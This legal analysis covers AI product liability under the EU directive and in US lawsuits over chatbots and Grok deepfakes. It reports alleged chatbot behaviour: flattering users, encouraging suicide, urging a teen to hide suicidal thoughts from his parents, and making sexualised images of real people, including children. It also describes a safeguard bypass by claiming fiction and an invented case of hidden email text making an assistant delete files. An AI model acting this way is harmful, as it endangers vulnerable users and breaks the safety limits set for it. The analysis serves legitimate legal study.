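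The court presumes that the product was defective if the company disobeys a disclosure order, the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If the defect is established and typically causes that kind of harm, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm.

Another rule, which may matter more for AI, applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because the technology is so complex. The claimant then need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. If an expert put the chance that a chatbot's design caused an illness at 65%, that might be enough, although a German judge would normally require much greater certainty. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works or why its workings make proof difficult. The developer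 can dispute every point, including whether proof was excessively difficult.

In a statement published by the Bundestag (2026), the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce (DIHK) objected that the disclosure rules conflict with German civil procedure. The industry federation BDI warned of abusive lawsuits and asked for a narrow interpretation and better protection of trade secrets, according to the Lobbyregister (2026). The fear of speculative claims has some basis, because the law does not define how plausible a claim must be before disclosure begins. But without disclosure, a family challenging a model that only the developer can examine might have no evidence except its own chat history.

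### Three invented cases

The directive covers only a few kinds of damage:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological illness;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

The directive does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or privacy violations by themselves. It removes the old limit on a manufacturer's total liability for injuries and the deductible that claimants used to bear for property damage.

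The table shows how the rules apply to a child harmed by a chatbot, a pensioner who loses money to a voice-cloning scam, and a woman whose private files are deleted by an attacker.

| Element | Child and chatbot | Cloned voice | Unpatched flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Disputed, because the harm came through text | Yes | Yes |
| Covered damage | Yes, illness | **No, only money** | Yes, private data |
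| Defect | Arguable | Doubtful, because the use was a crime | Yes, a known flaw left open |
| Causation | Difficult to prove | Clear | Clear |
| Likely result | Uncertain | Fails | Succeeds, perhaps for little money |

#### The child and the chatbot

Mia, 13, uses a general-purpose chatbot for homework, then talks to it about her weight for months. It praises her for skipping meals and draws up stricter and stricter diets. She ends up in hospital with an eating disorder.

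Her illness is clearly covered. A health insurer that pays for her treatment can take over that part of her claim. The developer might point out that its terms require adult users, but this would not help much if the developer could predict that children would use the chatbot anyway. The directive includes children's predictable behaviour among its examples of foreseeable use.

The developer's better argument is that Mia was harmed by information. Her lawyer would therefore have a stronger case by showing that the system had no working age check, or that it kept planning diets after she described fainting, than by relying on one bad piece of diet advice. These are complaints about the software's design, and test results might show that the developer knew about the problem.

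Causation is the other weak point, because eating disorders usually have several causes. The rule on excessive difficulty would help Mia, but she would still have to show that the chatbot's design probably contributed to her illness. Messages showing that she was already seriously ill before she first used it could defeat the claim. Even if her parents failed to notice what was happening, the developer would probably still owe her the full amount, because her parents are third parties. US families have brought similar claims after suicides and violence.

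#### The cloned voice

A fraudster copies a young man's voice from a short video, using a commercial service that doesn't require proof of the speaker's consent. Pretending to be him, the fraudster phones the man's grandmother, says he needs bail money and persuades her to transfer €18,000.

The voice software is a product and plainly helped to cause the loss, but the grandmother's claim fails because she lost only money. It would fail even if the company had received a thousand complaints about fraud. It would also fail if she had given a courier her jewellery, because the act covers property that is damaged or destroyed, not stolen. Her grandson has no claim under the act for the misuse of his voice, because a violation of privacy alone is not enough.

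If the shock made her ill, she could claim for the illness but not for the €18,000, which she would have lost even if she had stayed healthy. The company could then argue that fraud is not a lawful use, and she would have to show that the public is entitled to expect a check for consent. The first paragraph of Section 823 would not cover the €18,000 either, although American farmers won money from Syngenta for purely financial loss.

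#### The unpatched flaw

Anna installs an AI assistant on her laptop to sort her files and email. In March a security researcher tells its developer that hidden text in an email can make the assistant delete files. The developer does nothing. In June an attacker sends Anna such an email, and the assistant erases 20 years of family photographs.

This claim meets every requirement. The assistant is a product, the photographs are private data, and the developer left open a flaw it knew about and could have closed with an update. The attacker's crime does not reduce the developer's liability. If the developer had released an update in April and Anna had ignored it, she might share the blame, as A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) notes.

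But Anna may not receive much. If she has a free backup, she has lost nothing that the directive covers. If a specialist can recover the pictures for €900, the developer owes her €900. If nobody can recover them, the developer may owe her less than it would for repairable damage, because German law does not normally compensate for the sentimental value of lost belongings, and family photographs have almost no market price.

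She could also lose her claim if she sometimes used the pictures in her work as a photographer, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes even if the owner also uses them privately. The directive is more generous with property and would still cover a laptop that she used for both work and private life. If the attacker had published the photographs instead of deleting them, she would have to rely on data protection law.

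EU cybersecurity law may make such cases easier. On October 14, 2026, a Bundestag committee approved a bill to carry out the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, according to the Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026). From December 2027, when the main requirements apply, a court could presume a product defective on proof that the company broke one of them.

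### Does product liability suit software?

The Bundestag's legal affairs committee heard experts on the bill on April 13, 2026. Wagner listed the inclusion of software among the reform's new features and thought all of them were open to debate. The debate could change little in Germany because the directive had already settled these points, but it will influence how broadly judges apply the act.

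The main objection is that hosted software resembles a service. A German tax adviser who gives bad advice is generally liable only for carelessness. A company that sells a tax program that makes the same mistake could be liable under the new act without fault, if the mistake caused a kind of damage the act covers. A chapter in the volume by Ebers and colleagues discusses software under the heading of service liability "through the back door". The directive excludes services, except for digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system.

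The comparison with a tax adviser leaves out the scale of software. An adviser deals with one client at a time, whereas a software developer, like a carmaker, makes one set of design decisions for millions of users and can spread the cost of injuries across them. Hosted software also fits the new rules better than a toaster does in terms of the maker's continuing control, which Schmidt-Kessel put at the centre of the reform.

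The objection is stronger for highly adaptable systems. A carmaker knows roughly what its car will do on the road, but a chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on what each user writes. All complex software also contains errors. The directive addresses this by defining a defect as a lack of safety rather than a failure to work well, so a program is not defective merely because it gives a wrong train time. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to decide which software errors justify compensation.

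### The AI Act and the directive that Brussels withdrew

The EU's AI Act sets out what developers must do before anyone is hurt. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give useful information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

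These duties do not give an injured person a right to compensation, but breaching one could help prove a defect. The court would presume a defect only if the duty was a product safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. A missing summary of training data would not help Mia, but a failure to test for dangerous behaviour might. The developer would reply that the AI Act's testing duty concerns large-scale risks, not one child's health.

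The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. According to a Council of the EU draft of the product liability directive, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over damage from AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. As a result, someone who sues an AI developer under section 823 cannot rely on the new disclosure rules or presumptions for that claim. The withdrawn directive would probably not have helped the grandmother, because it was meant to make existing claims easier to prove, not to create a new right to recover lost money.

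### Collective claims in Europe

Small losses like Anna's are rarely worth a lawsuit unless many people can sue together. The product liability directive leaves collective claims to other laws, above all a 2020 EU directive on representative actions. In Germany, an approved consumer association can sue a company for compensation on behalf of consumers whose claims are essentially similar. At least 50 consumers must plausibly be affected. Unlike members of an American class, consumers must register to take part.

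The German medical technology association BVMed (2026) told its members that this type of action makes collective claims easier and that litigation funding is growing. But German law does not allow these actions if an outside funder has been promised more than 10% of what the company pays. An investor may therefore see little profit in a case with small individual losses, even if the total is large.

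If the flaw in Anna's assistant deleted files on 10,000 computers and recovery cost an average of €900 per computer, the total loss would be €9 million. The claims would be similar enough to bring together because the same flaw caused the same kind of loss. The court would still have to exclude people with backups or professional files. The directive also allows a court to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. That rule comes from physical goods, but it should suit identical copies of a program.

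Mia's case would be much harder to combine with others. An association could ask a court to decide whether the chatbot's lack of an age check was a defect. But each child has a different medical history and had different conversations with the chatbot, so a request for compensation would probably face the same difficulty as the AirTag class action.

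## Chatbots blamed for suicide and violence

American families have brought real suits much like Mia's invented one. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. He had grown attached to a chatbot that was based on a *Game of Thrones* character and spoke to him as a romantic partner. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Her lawyers call it the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company.

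### When a chatbot counts as a product

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of Garcia's claims go forward. At that stage, the judge had to assume that the allegations were true.

The defendants argued that the app was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Some good precedents supported them, since courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products and so had rejected claims that *Dungeons & Dragons* or a violent video game had led someone to cause harm. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft taxi app as a product when an injured man said that the app itself had distracted a driver.

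Conway divided Garcia's complaint along the same line, treating Character.AI as a product as far as the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore bring product claims over the lack of an age check or any way to report a problem or exclude indecent content, and over the human mannerisms the company had given its characters, but not over the ideas a character expressed about suicide.

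The line between design and words is hard to draw. Making a character stammer to seem nervous is a design choice, but the stammer consists of words. Conway reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations "were only possible" because of the alleged design defects. A lawyer could say the same of almost any conversation with a chatbot, so this reasoning could allow many of the complaints about words that the line is supposed to exclude. European courts will face a similar difficulty under the new directive, which covers software but not information.

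The method came from litigation over social media, in which lawyers for teenagers tried to get around Section 230 by attacking features such as endless scrolling instead of users' posts. In 2023 a federal judge in California accepted that some of these features were similar enough to physical goods for product liability to apply. A California state court disagreed that year but allowed negligence claims. In March 2026 a jury found that the companies behind Instagram and YouTube had been negligent in designing and running their platforms, and that their negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) traces this development into the chatbot cases and warns that it could lead to broad liability for how companies engineer digital products.

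Families suing chatbot companies use the same method for a different reason. The companies' own software writes the harmful text, so the families' claims are less at risk from a law about other people's posts and more at risk from the rule that ideas are not products.

### Speech, duty and the supplier of the model

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred every claim because their users had a right to receive the characters' messages. Conway agreed that a company may defend its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas. Conway drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Barrett wondered whether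 a platform that leaves its decisions to an AI tool has made any expressive choice.

This may be the weakest part of the ruling. A reader's interest in a text does not obviously depend on who wrote it, and Conway quoted Justice Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech," not speakers. She left the question open for later in the case.

On negligence, the defendants pointed out that in Florida nobody is ordinarily liable for another person's suicide unless they had custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia argued that controlling an app aimed at minors was comparable. Conway found no authority for that, but she accepted a second argument, that under Florida law anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others owes them reasonable care if they can control the risk. The company had allegedly known of the dangers and released the app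 anyway. Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, notes that this is a low threshold and that courts in other states might not find a duty on the same facts.

Two Google employees left in November 2021 to start Character Technologies, which made the app. While at Google, they had developed LaMDA, a conversational model that the company refused to release to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google later supplied Character Technologies with computing power, and in August 2024 it paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the technology and brought the founders back.

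A company that supplies a part is liable if the part itself is defective, or if the company plays a substantial role in building the part into a product and this makes the product defective. Google had made the technology behind LaMDA public, though not the model itself, and Conway said Character.AI's use of something similar would not be enough. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own intellectual property and AI technology and had supplied computing services without which the app could not exist. These allegations were enough for the claim to continue. Google strongly disagreed and said it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

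Conway also let Garcia claim that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing. The alleged evidence included Google research in which employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. It is uncomfortable that safety research can count against a company, particularly one that acted on its concerns by keeping the model private. But the claim also required substantial help, and Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. A developer that sells every customer the same access to its model would be in a better position than Google.

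The only claim Conway dismissed outright was for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal before trial. Court filings on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, who had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, CNN). The filings did not disclose the terms, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Florida court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

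Conway's ruling therefore remains one trial judge's view of untested allegations, and other courts do not have to follow it. Nobody had to prove that the app caused Sewell's death. The defence could have cited a therapist's diagnosis of anxiety and a mood disorder, although the therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.

### The misuse defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Character Technologies would have struggled to call Sewell's use of its app misuse, because emotional conversations with a character are close to what the app is for. OpenAI, which makes the general-purpose chatbot ChatGPT, has openly cited misuse in its defense.

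Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They alleged that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

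In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI argued that, if anything could be called a cause of the death, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's misuse and unauthorised, improper, unintended and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to Futurism. It also cited its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid users to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or to bypass its safeguards, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Users also agree not to rely on the output "as a sole source of truth", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

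Lawyers often plead every defence that might apply, so OpenAI's long list does not show which one it expects to succeed. "Unforeseeable use" looks like the weakest, because a company that bans a use by name has foreseen it. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). These referrals are evidence of care, but they also suggest that the software could detect the danger. The Raines can ask why the conversations continued after dozens of them.

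In California, foreseeable misuse can at most reduce a strict liability award, and jurors may be reluctant to assign much of the blame to a suicidal 16-year-old.

OpenAI can defend itself better by arguing that the Raines' son got round its safeguards than by arguing that he broke its terms of use. The Raines themselves said that he easily bypassed the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was "building a character". A novelist might give the same reason and deserve an answer. But a safeguard that fails whenever a user mentions fiction is like a machine guard that workers can easily remove, and a maker may have to plan for workers removing it.

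Like the Canadian immobilisers in the case against Hyundai and Kia, the alleged copyright filter could be evidence that the company already had a safer design. The comparison is imperfect because a request for a song's lyrics is fairly easy to recognise, whereas a despairing message may come from a poet, a worried friend or someone in immediate danger. Ending the conversation could also leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. A jury applying the risk-utility test would have to consider these drawbacks, along with milder alternatives such as alerting a parent.

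#### What terms of use can and cannot do

Using the terms as a defence has several problems, the first being whether they bind a child. Garcia disaffirmed any contract her son had made as a minor, and the Raines could try to do the same. Whether the terms bind an adult often depends on how the company presented them. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" about updated terms and that user interface details "matter a ton".

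Even binding terms do not make a product safer. A rule against discussing self-harm is easy to write and will have little effect on a person thinking about suicide. Courts that do not accept a warning as an excuse for an easily corrected design have good reason to treat a prohibition the same way. The terms are still useful to OpenAI as evidence of what it intended, and possibly of a user's own fault. They would be more persuasive if OpenAI had also enforced them, such as by checking for a parent's consent.

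The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had released GPT-4o, the model Adam used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter, according to The Decoder. He also said that ChatGPT had advised Adam against telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI had no explanation for his last hours, when ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged him (The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safety Before Fatal Suicide Case*).

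OpenAI also said that Adam had a history of depression and suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that he was taking medication that might have made them worse. This argument is about causation, and it may prove more important than the one about misuse. OpenAI promised in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to handle such cases with care, transparency and respect.

### Dozens of suits before one judge

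In November 2025 OpenAI faced seven more suits in California. Four came from families who had lost a relative to suicide or after a mental health crisis, and three from people who said ChatGPT had harmed their mental health. The plaintiffs asked the state courts to coordinate their suits with the Raines' case. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed in San Francisco Superior Court and added four newer cases, for a total of 12. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is formally Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431.

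Coordination is California's version of federal multidistrict litigation (MDL). It is meant to avoid conflicting rulings in suits from different counties. The petitioners wanted one judge to manage the trials as well as the earlier stages.

The petitioners blamed much the same features in every case. They said ChatGPT remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy, agreed too readily with users, prompted them to keep talking and was available at any hour, and that together these features fostered psychological dependency. Constant availability is also one of the main reasons people find a chatbot useful, and memory lets it help with a long project. It would be easier to prove that a safer design could have avoided the excessive agreement, because few users would find a chatbot less useful if it stopped endorsing delusions.

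Some of the suits also accuse OpenAI of breaking a California criminal law against deliberately helping or encouraging a suicide, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. If a court agreed, the families could use the breach as proof of negligence. But deliberateness would be hard to prove, because a program has no intentions in the ordinary legal sense and the families would probably have to show that someone at the company acted deliberately.

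OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the plaintiff in another death case opposed it. The Raines had sued first and had the most to lose from waiting. Murphy's order paused the cases and blocked both motions about evidence and further challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over.

The litigation has grown quickly. At a hearing on July 24, 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to at least 50, and the proceedings could last years (Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime partner, now also faces some of these claims.

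Lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco on October 14. One is for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering. If the evidence supports that account, OpenAI could not point to an earlier illness as it has in the Raine case. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described the families in the coordinated cases as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

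### People who never used the chatbot

The Raines and the Habibs lost the person who was using ChatGPT. Other plaintiffs say that a user hurt someone else.

A woman sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

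OpenAI's first argument is strong if the law requires it to have foreseen this particular crime. But the Florida rule that Conway applied to Character.AI requires only a foreseeable general risk of harm to others. Under that rule, OpenAI would do better to dispute whether it could control the risk or whether its software caused the attack. Another federal judge in Florida is not bound by Conway's reading of the state's law.

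The seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI had much more specific knowledge. According to Michigan Public (2026), the company had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning". The families say OpenAI was negligent not to tell the authorities and that its chatbot was defective. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* that they accuse the company of deciding not to alert the authorities.

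These suits combine two duties that should be treated differently. The duty to design a chatbot so that it does not help plan an attack concerns the company's own product. Courts have found a similar duty for Hyundai, Kia and Apple, though only at early stages of litigation. A duty to call the police concerns another person's conduct, and American law usually imposes it only where there is a special relationship. A psychotherapist has one with a patient, and in 1976 California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff* that a therapist may have to protect someone whom a patient threatens. OpenAI can argue that it has no such relationship with its users, who by its own count numbered more than 700 million a week in August 2025.

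A reporting duty would also harm people who have done nothing wrong. If companies reported every flagged account and, to use an invented figure, one in a thousand belonged to a real attacker, the police would receive 999 reports about people such as novelists, gamers and angry teenagers for each useful one. These false reports are a good reason to limit the duty to serious and specific threats that a person has reviewed. They hardly justify letting a flagged user keep discussing an attack with the chatbot, since the company can close the account without telling anyone.

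In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ruled in the case of a woman who said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to plan threats against her and would do so again. The judge kept the man's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, while her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. The order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI owed her damages.

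#### One set of conversations, two deaths

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The two deaths led to separate suits, which allow an unusually direct comparison between a user and a user's victim. A suit in state court concerns Adams's death, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court over his. Both suits rely on strict liability and negligence, among other claims, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

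OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit because it was so similar to the first. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, even though they share key facts, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault in either death.

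The table sets out how the two kinds of claim differ.

| Issue | The user | The user's victim |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | May apply, if they bind the user | Do not apply, because the victim never agreed to them |
| The injured person's own conduct | Can reduce the award | Usually played no part |
| Warnings | Might have helped the user or a parent | Useless unless they reach the victim or the police |
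| Causation | Other reasons for an illness or suicide | The same doubts, plus a crime by someone else |
| Most useful evidence | The conversations and the safeguards that failed | A flag or complaint about that user before the attack |

Adams's side has the more sympathetic claim, but in most respects it is harder to win. Nobody can accuse her of misusing ChatGPT, but OpenAI can argue that her son's crime was a superseding cause. New York's highest court accepted that argument in a case over the Buffalo shooting, though its ruling is less of an obstacle to plaintiffs like Garcia or the Raines, whose child was the user, than to victims of violence.

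California law may favor victims more, because a foreseeable crime does not break the chain of causation there. But murder is not as obvious a use for a chatbot as stalking is for a tracker. The plaintiffs would do better to argue that OpenAI could foresee a narrower danger, that a chatbot's constant agreement with a paranoid person may make him more dangerous to the people he fears.

### Suing over the safety claims

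State attorneys general have found a way around many of these obstacles. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its 83-page complaint calls ChatGPT a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and it seeks to hold Altman personally liable (Stan 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). The state is suing under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and under judge-made law.

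On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI that share the same lawyers and many identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They object to statements that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" and to app ratings that presented it as suitable from age 12 or 13. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

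For a claim like this, it hardly matters whether OpenAI intended people to discuss suicide or violence with ChatGPT. The alleged wrong is the company's promise that the product was safe, which it made before any particular conversation took place. Evidence about evading safeguards can also help either side. In the Raine case, OpenAI argues that evading its safeguards was misuse. The states say that some safeguards are easy to evade, which supports their argument that the safety claims were false.

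This approach also avoids the hardest questions of causation, because a state does not usually have to prove that a chatbot caused a given death or that a particular parent read a given statement. The farmers who sued Syngenta for false advertising lost partly because only one of more than 100 had seen the company's letter.

The states still have to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading, and some of those statements are vague. "Trustworthy" may be just ordinary sales talk. The states also cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, but the judge in the PepsiCo case ruled that a company's hopes for the future are not false statements of fact. An age rating is a stronger basis for a claim because it is a definite statement to parents about who can use the app.

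A company could respond by promising less. If OpenAI stopped calling ChatGPT safe, the claim about its marketing would weaken even if the chatbot did not change. Florida's broader accusation that ChatGPT is dangerous would remain, but to prove it the state may have to address misuse and causation after all. The families gain little directly from a penalty paid to a state, although documents that emerge in these suits might help them.

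### Why the injured sue one by one

A day before the eight states sued, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in federal court in California over the company's acquisition of children's data. If OpenAI followed the same practices with every child, evidence about those practices could answer most of the questions for the whole class.

The injury suits lack that advantage. In the petition for coordination, the plaintiffs' lawyers said that common issues outweighed the "individual differences", but they also called the suits "mass tort cases" and did not propose a class. The people in the suits range from teenagers to a man of 48, and some died while others are recovering. One had a documented history of depression, while another allegedly had no history of illness. Even if a jury found that ChatGPT agreed too readily with everyone, it would still have to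 decide how that affected each person, as with the AirTag alerts. The claims over ordinary loss, such as the price of a subscription, also can't provide a shared formula, because they cover too little of the harm when a child has died.

Such cases can proceed without a class, as the social media litigation has. It includes thousands of claims, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, and the courts chose a few for bellwether trials. The results of these test trials bind only the parties involved, but they help both sides judge what the remaining claims are worth. The March 2026 verdict against the owners of Instagram and YouTube came from a bellwether trial.

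A federal judge refused to end the states' case against Meta, Instagram's owner, before an August trial, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*, and Meta settled with the states that month. The verdict and the settlement make the design-based theory a more credible threat to chatbot companies, because lawyers can now point out that one jury has accepted it and that a large company has paid to resolve similar accusations. Neither obliges another court to call a chatbot defective.

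Families who sue chatbot makers may also face the kind of dispute over evidence now arising in the next social media trials. In September 2026 the companies and the teenagers suing them argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). Such evidence may be relevant to what caused an illness, but a parent who sues over a child's death may then have to answer questions in public about other problems in the child's life.

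## Sexual images made with Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, advertised that its chatbot Grok could make sexual images, whereas OpenAI never advertised ChatGPT as a tool for planning violence or suicide. People whose photographs Grok altered are now suing xAI, which renamed itself SpaceXAI in July 2026.

On January 2, 2026, a woman in South Carolina posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on Musk's social network X, where Grok replies to users who tag it. By the next morning, another user had asked Grok to alter the photograph, and Grok had publicly posted a picture of her in a revealing bikini. Three weeks later she filed a proposed class action in San Jose, *Doe v. X.AI Corp.* (2026), alleging that X took three days to remove the picture and that more than 100 people saw it. The suit now has four plaintiffs, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.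 One is a man, and another, who apparently does not use X, alleges that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child.

Three Tennessee teenagers filed a separate proposed class action in March. In *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp.* (2026), they allege that someone used a phone app to turn ordinary photographs of them into sexual images, then traded them online. In July their lawyers added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. One new plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 images from a single childhood photograph.

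The table lists the claims in the two original complaints. For the March suit, it gives the classes in the July version of the complaint, as described by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the plaintiffs.

| | January suit | March suit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed nationwide classes | People whom Grok showed in "sexualized or revealing deepfakes" without their consent | People whose real images as minors were turned into sexual ones, with one class for Grok and one for apps built on Stability AI's models |
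| Product claims | Design defect, manufacturing defect, negligence | Design defect, negligence |
| Privacy and reputation | Use of likeness, defamation, intrusion, California's constitutional right to privacy | Use of likeness |
| Federal claims | None | Making, distributing and possessing child abuse images; profiting from sex trafficking |
| Other claims | Public nuisance, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unfair competition | The same, plus negligent infliction of distress, careless safety efforts and failure to report abuse |

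Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, filed an individual suit against xAI in New York in January. She argues that Grok is a defective product and a public nuisance. In August another plaintiff filed a proposed class action alleging that xAI reuses abusive images to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

### How close the advertising came

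When xAI announced Grok in 2023, it promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Its image tool, Grok Imagine, followed in August 2025 with a "spicy" mode. An employee wrote that the mode "can do nudity". Musk defended it by comparing it to the contest between VHS and Betamax videotapes, apparently because pornography was easier to find on VHS.

In late December xAI opened image editing on X to everyone, and on New Year's Eve Musk asked Grok for an image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. Doe's lawyers cite a New York Times estimate that at least 41% were sexualised images of women.

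The plaintiffs also compare xAI's safeguards with those of OpenAI and Google, which they say remove sexual material from their training images, block suspicious requests and check each finished picture before showing it. In its published instructions, xAI told Grok that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" by default and that "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. A separate instruction prohibited child abuse images.

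This comparison is less clear than the plaintiffs suggest. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR report, 2025 updates to Google's and OpenAI's image tools also let users strip people down to bikinis. Both companies' chatbots refused such a request when NPR tested them in 2026.

xAI's actions after the outcry may be more damaging. On January 8 it limited image editing on X to paying subscribers, and Grok's refusals to other users included a link to buy a subscription. Researchers estimated that Grok was still making 1,500 sexualised images an hour the next day. xAI could hardly claim to be unaware of a use that had just caused a worldwide scandal, though it could say that paying customers are easier to identify and so less likely to break the law. A week later it blocked sexualised edits of real people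 in some countries, though allegedly not in the United States.

The teenagers' lawyers also quote posts in which Grok's account appears to admit altering pictures of children. These posts are poor evidence, because when Doe complained to Grok, it denied being able to edit images, and Hendrix (2026) notes in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* that such replies are typically unreliable.

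xAI therefore advertised sexual images, but not sexual images of real people without their consent, and certainly not of children. That gap is narrow, because software cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it has agreed. The teenagers go further and plead that the people who made the images "used Grok as intended". If a jury agreed, xAI could not call the use unforeseeable.

But a win on that basis would be a weak precedent against other developers. A company that bans sexual edits and blocks most of them could argue that xAI lost because of what it had promoted. A ruling that xAI should have checked the images Grok generated, regardless of how it advertised Grok, would affect far more companies.

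### Stability AI and the model anyone can download

The claim against Stability AI is a better test for other developers because it does not depend on anything like a "spicy" mode. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, modify it and remove its restrictions. Stability AI generally cannot see what users ask for.

The three teenagers originally alleged that the app on the perpetrator's phone ran on Grok. The amended complaint adds that the app relied on Stability AI's tools. If the app did not use Grok, the three have no claim against xAI over their own images, and the case against xAI will depend on the two new plaintiffs, whose images allegedly came directly from Grok.

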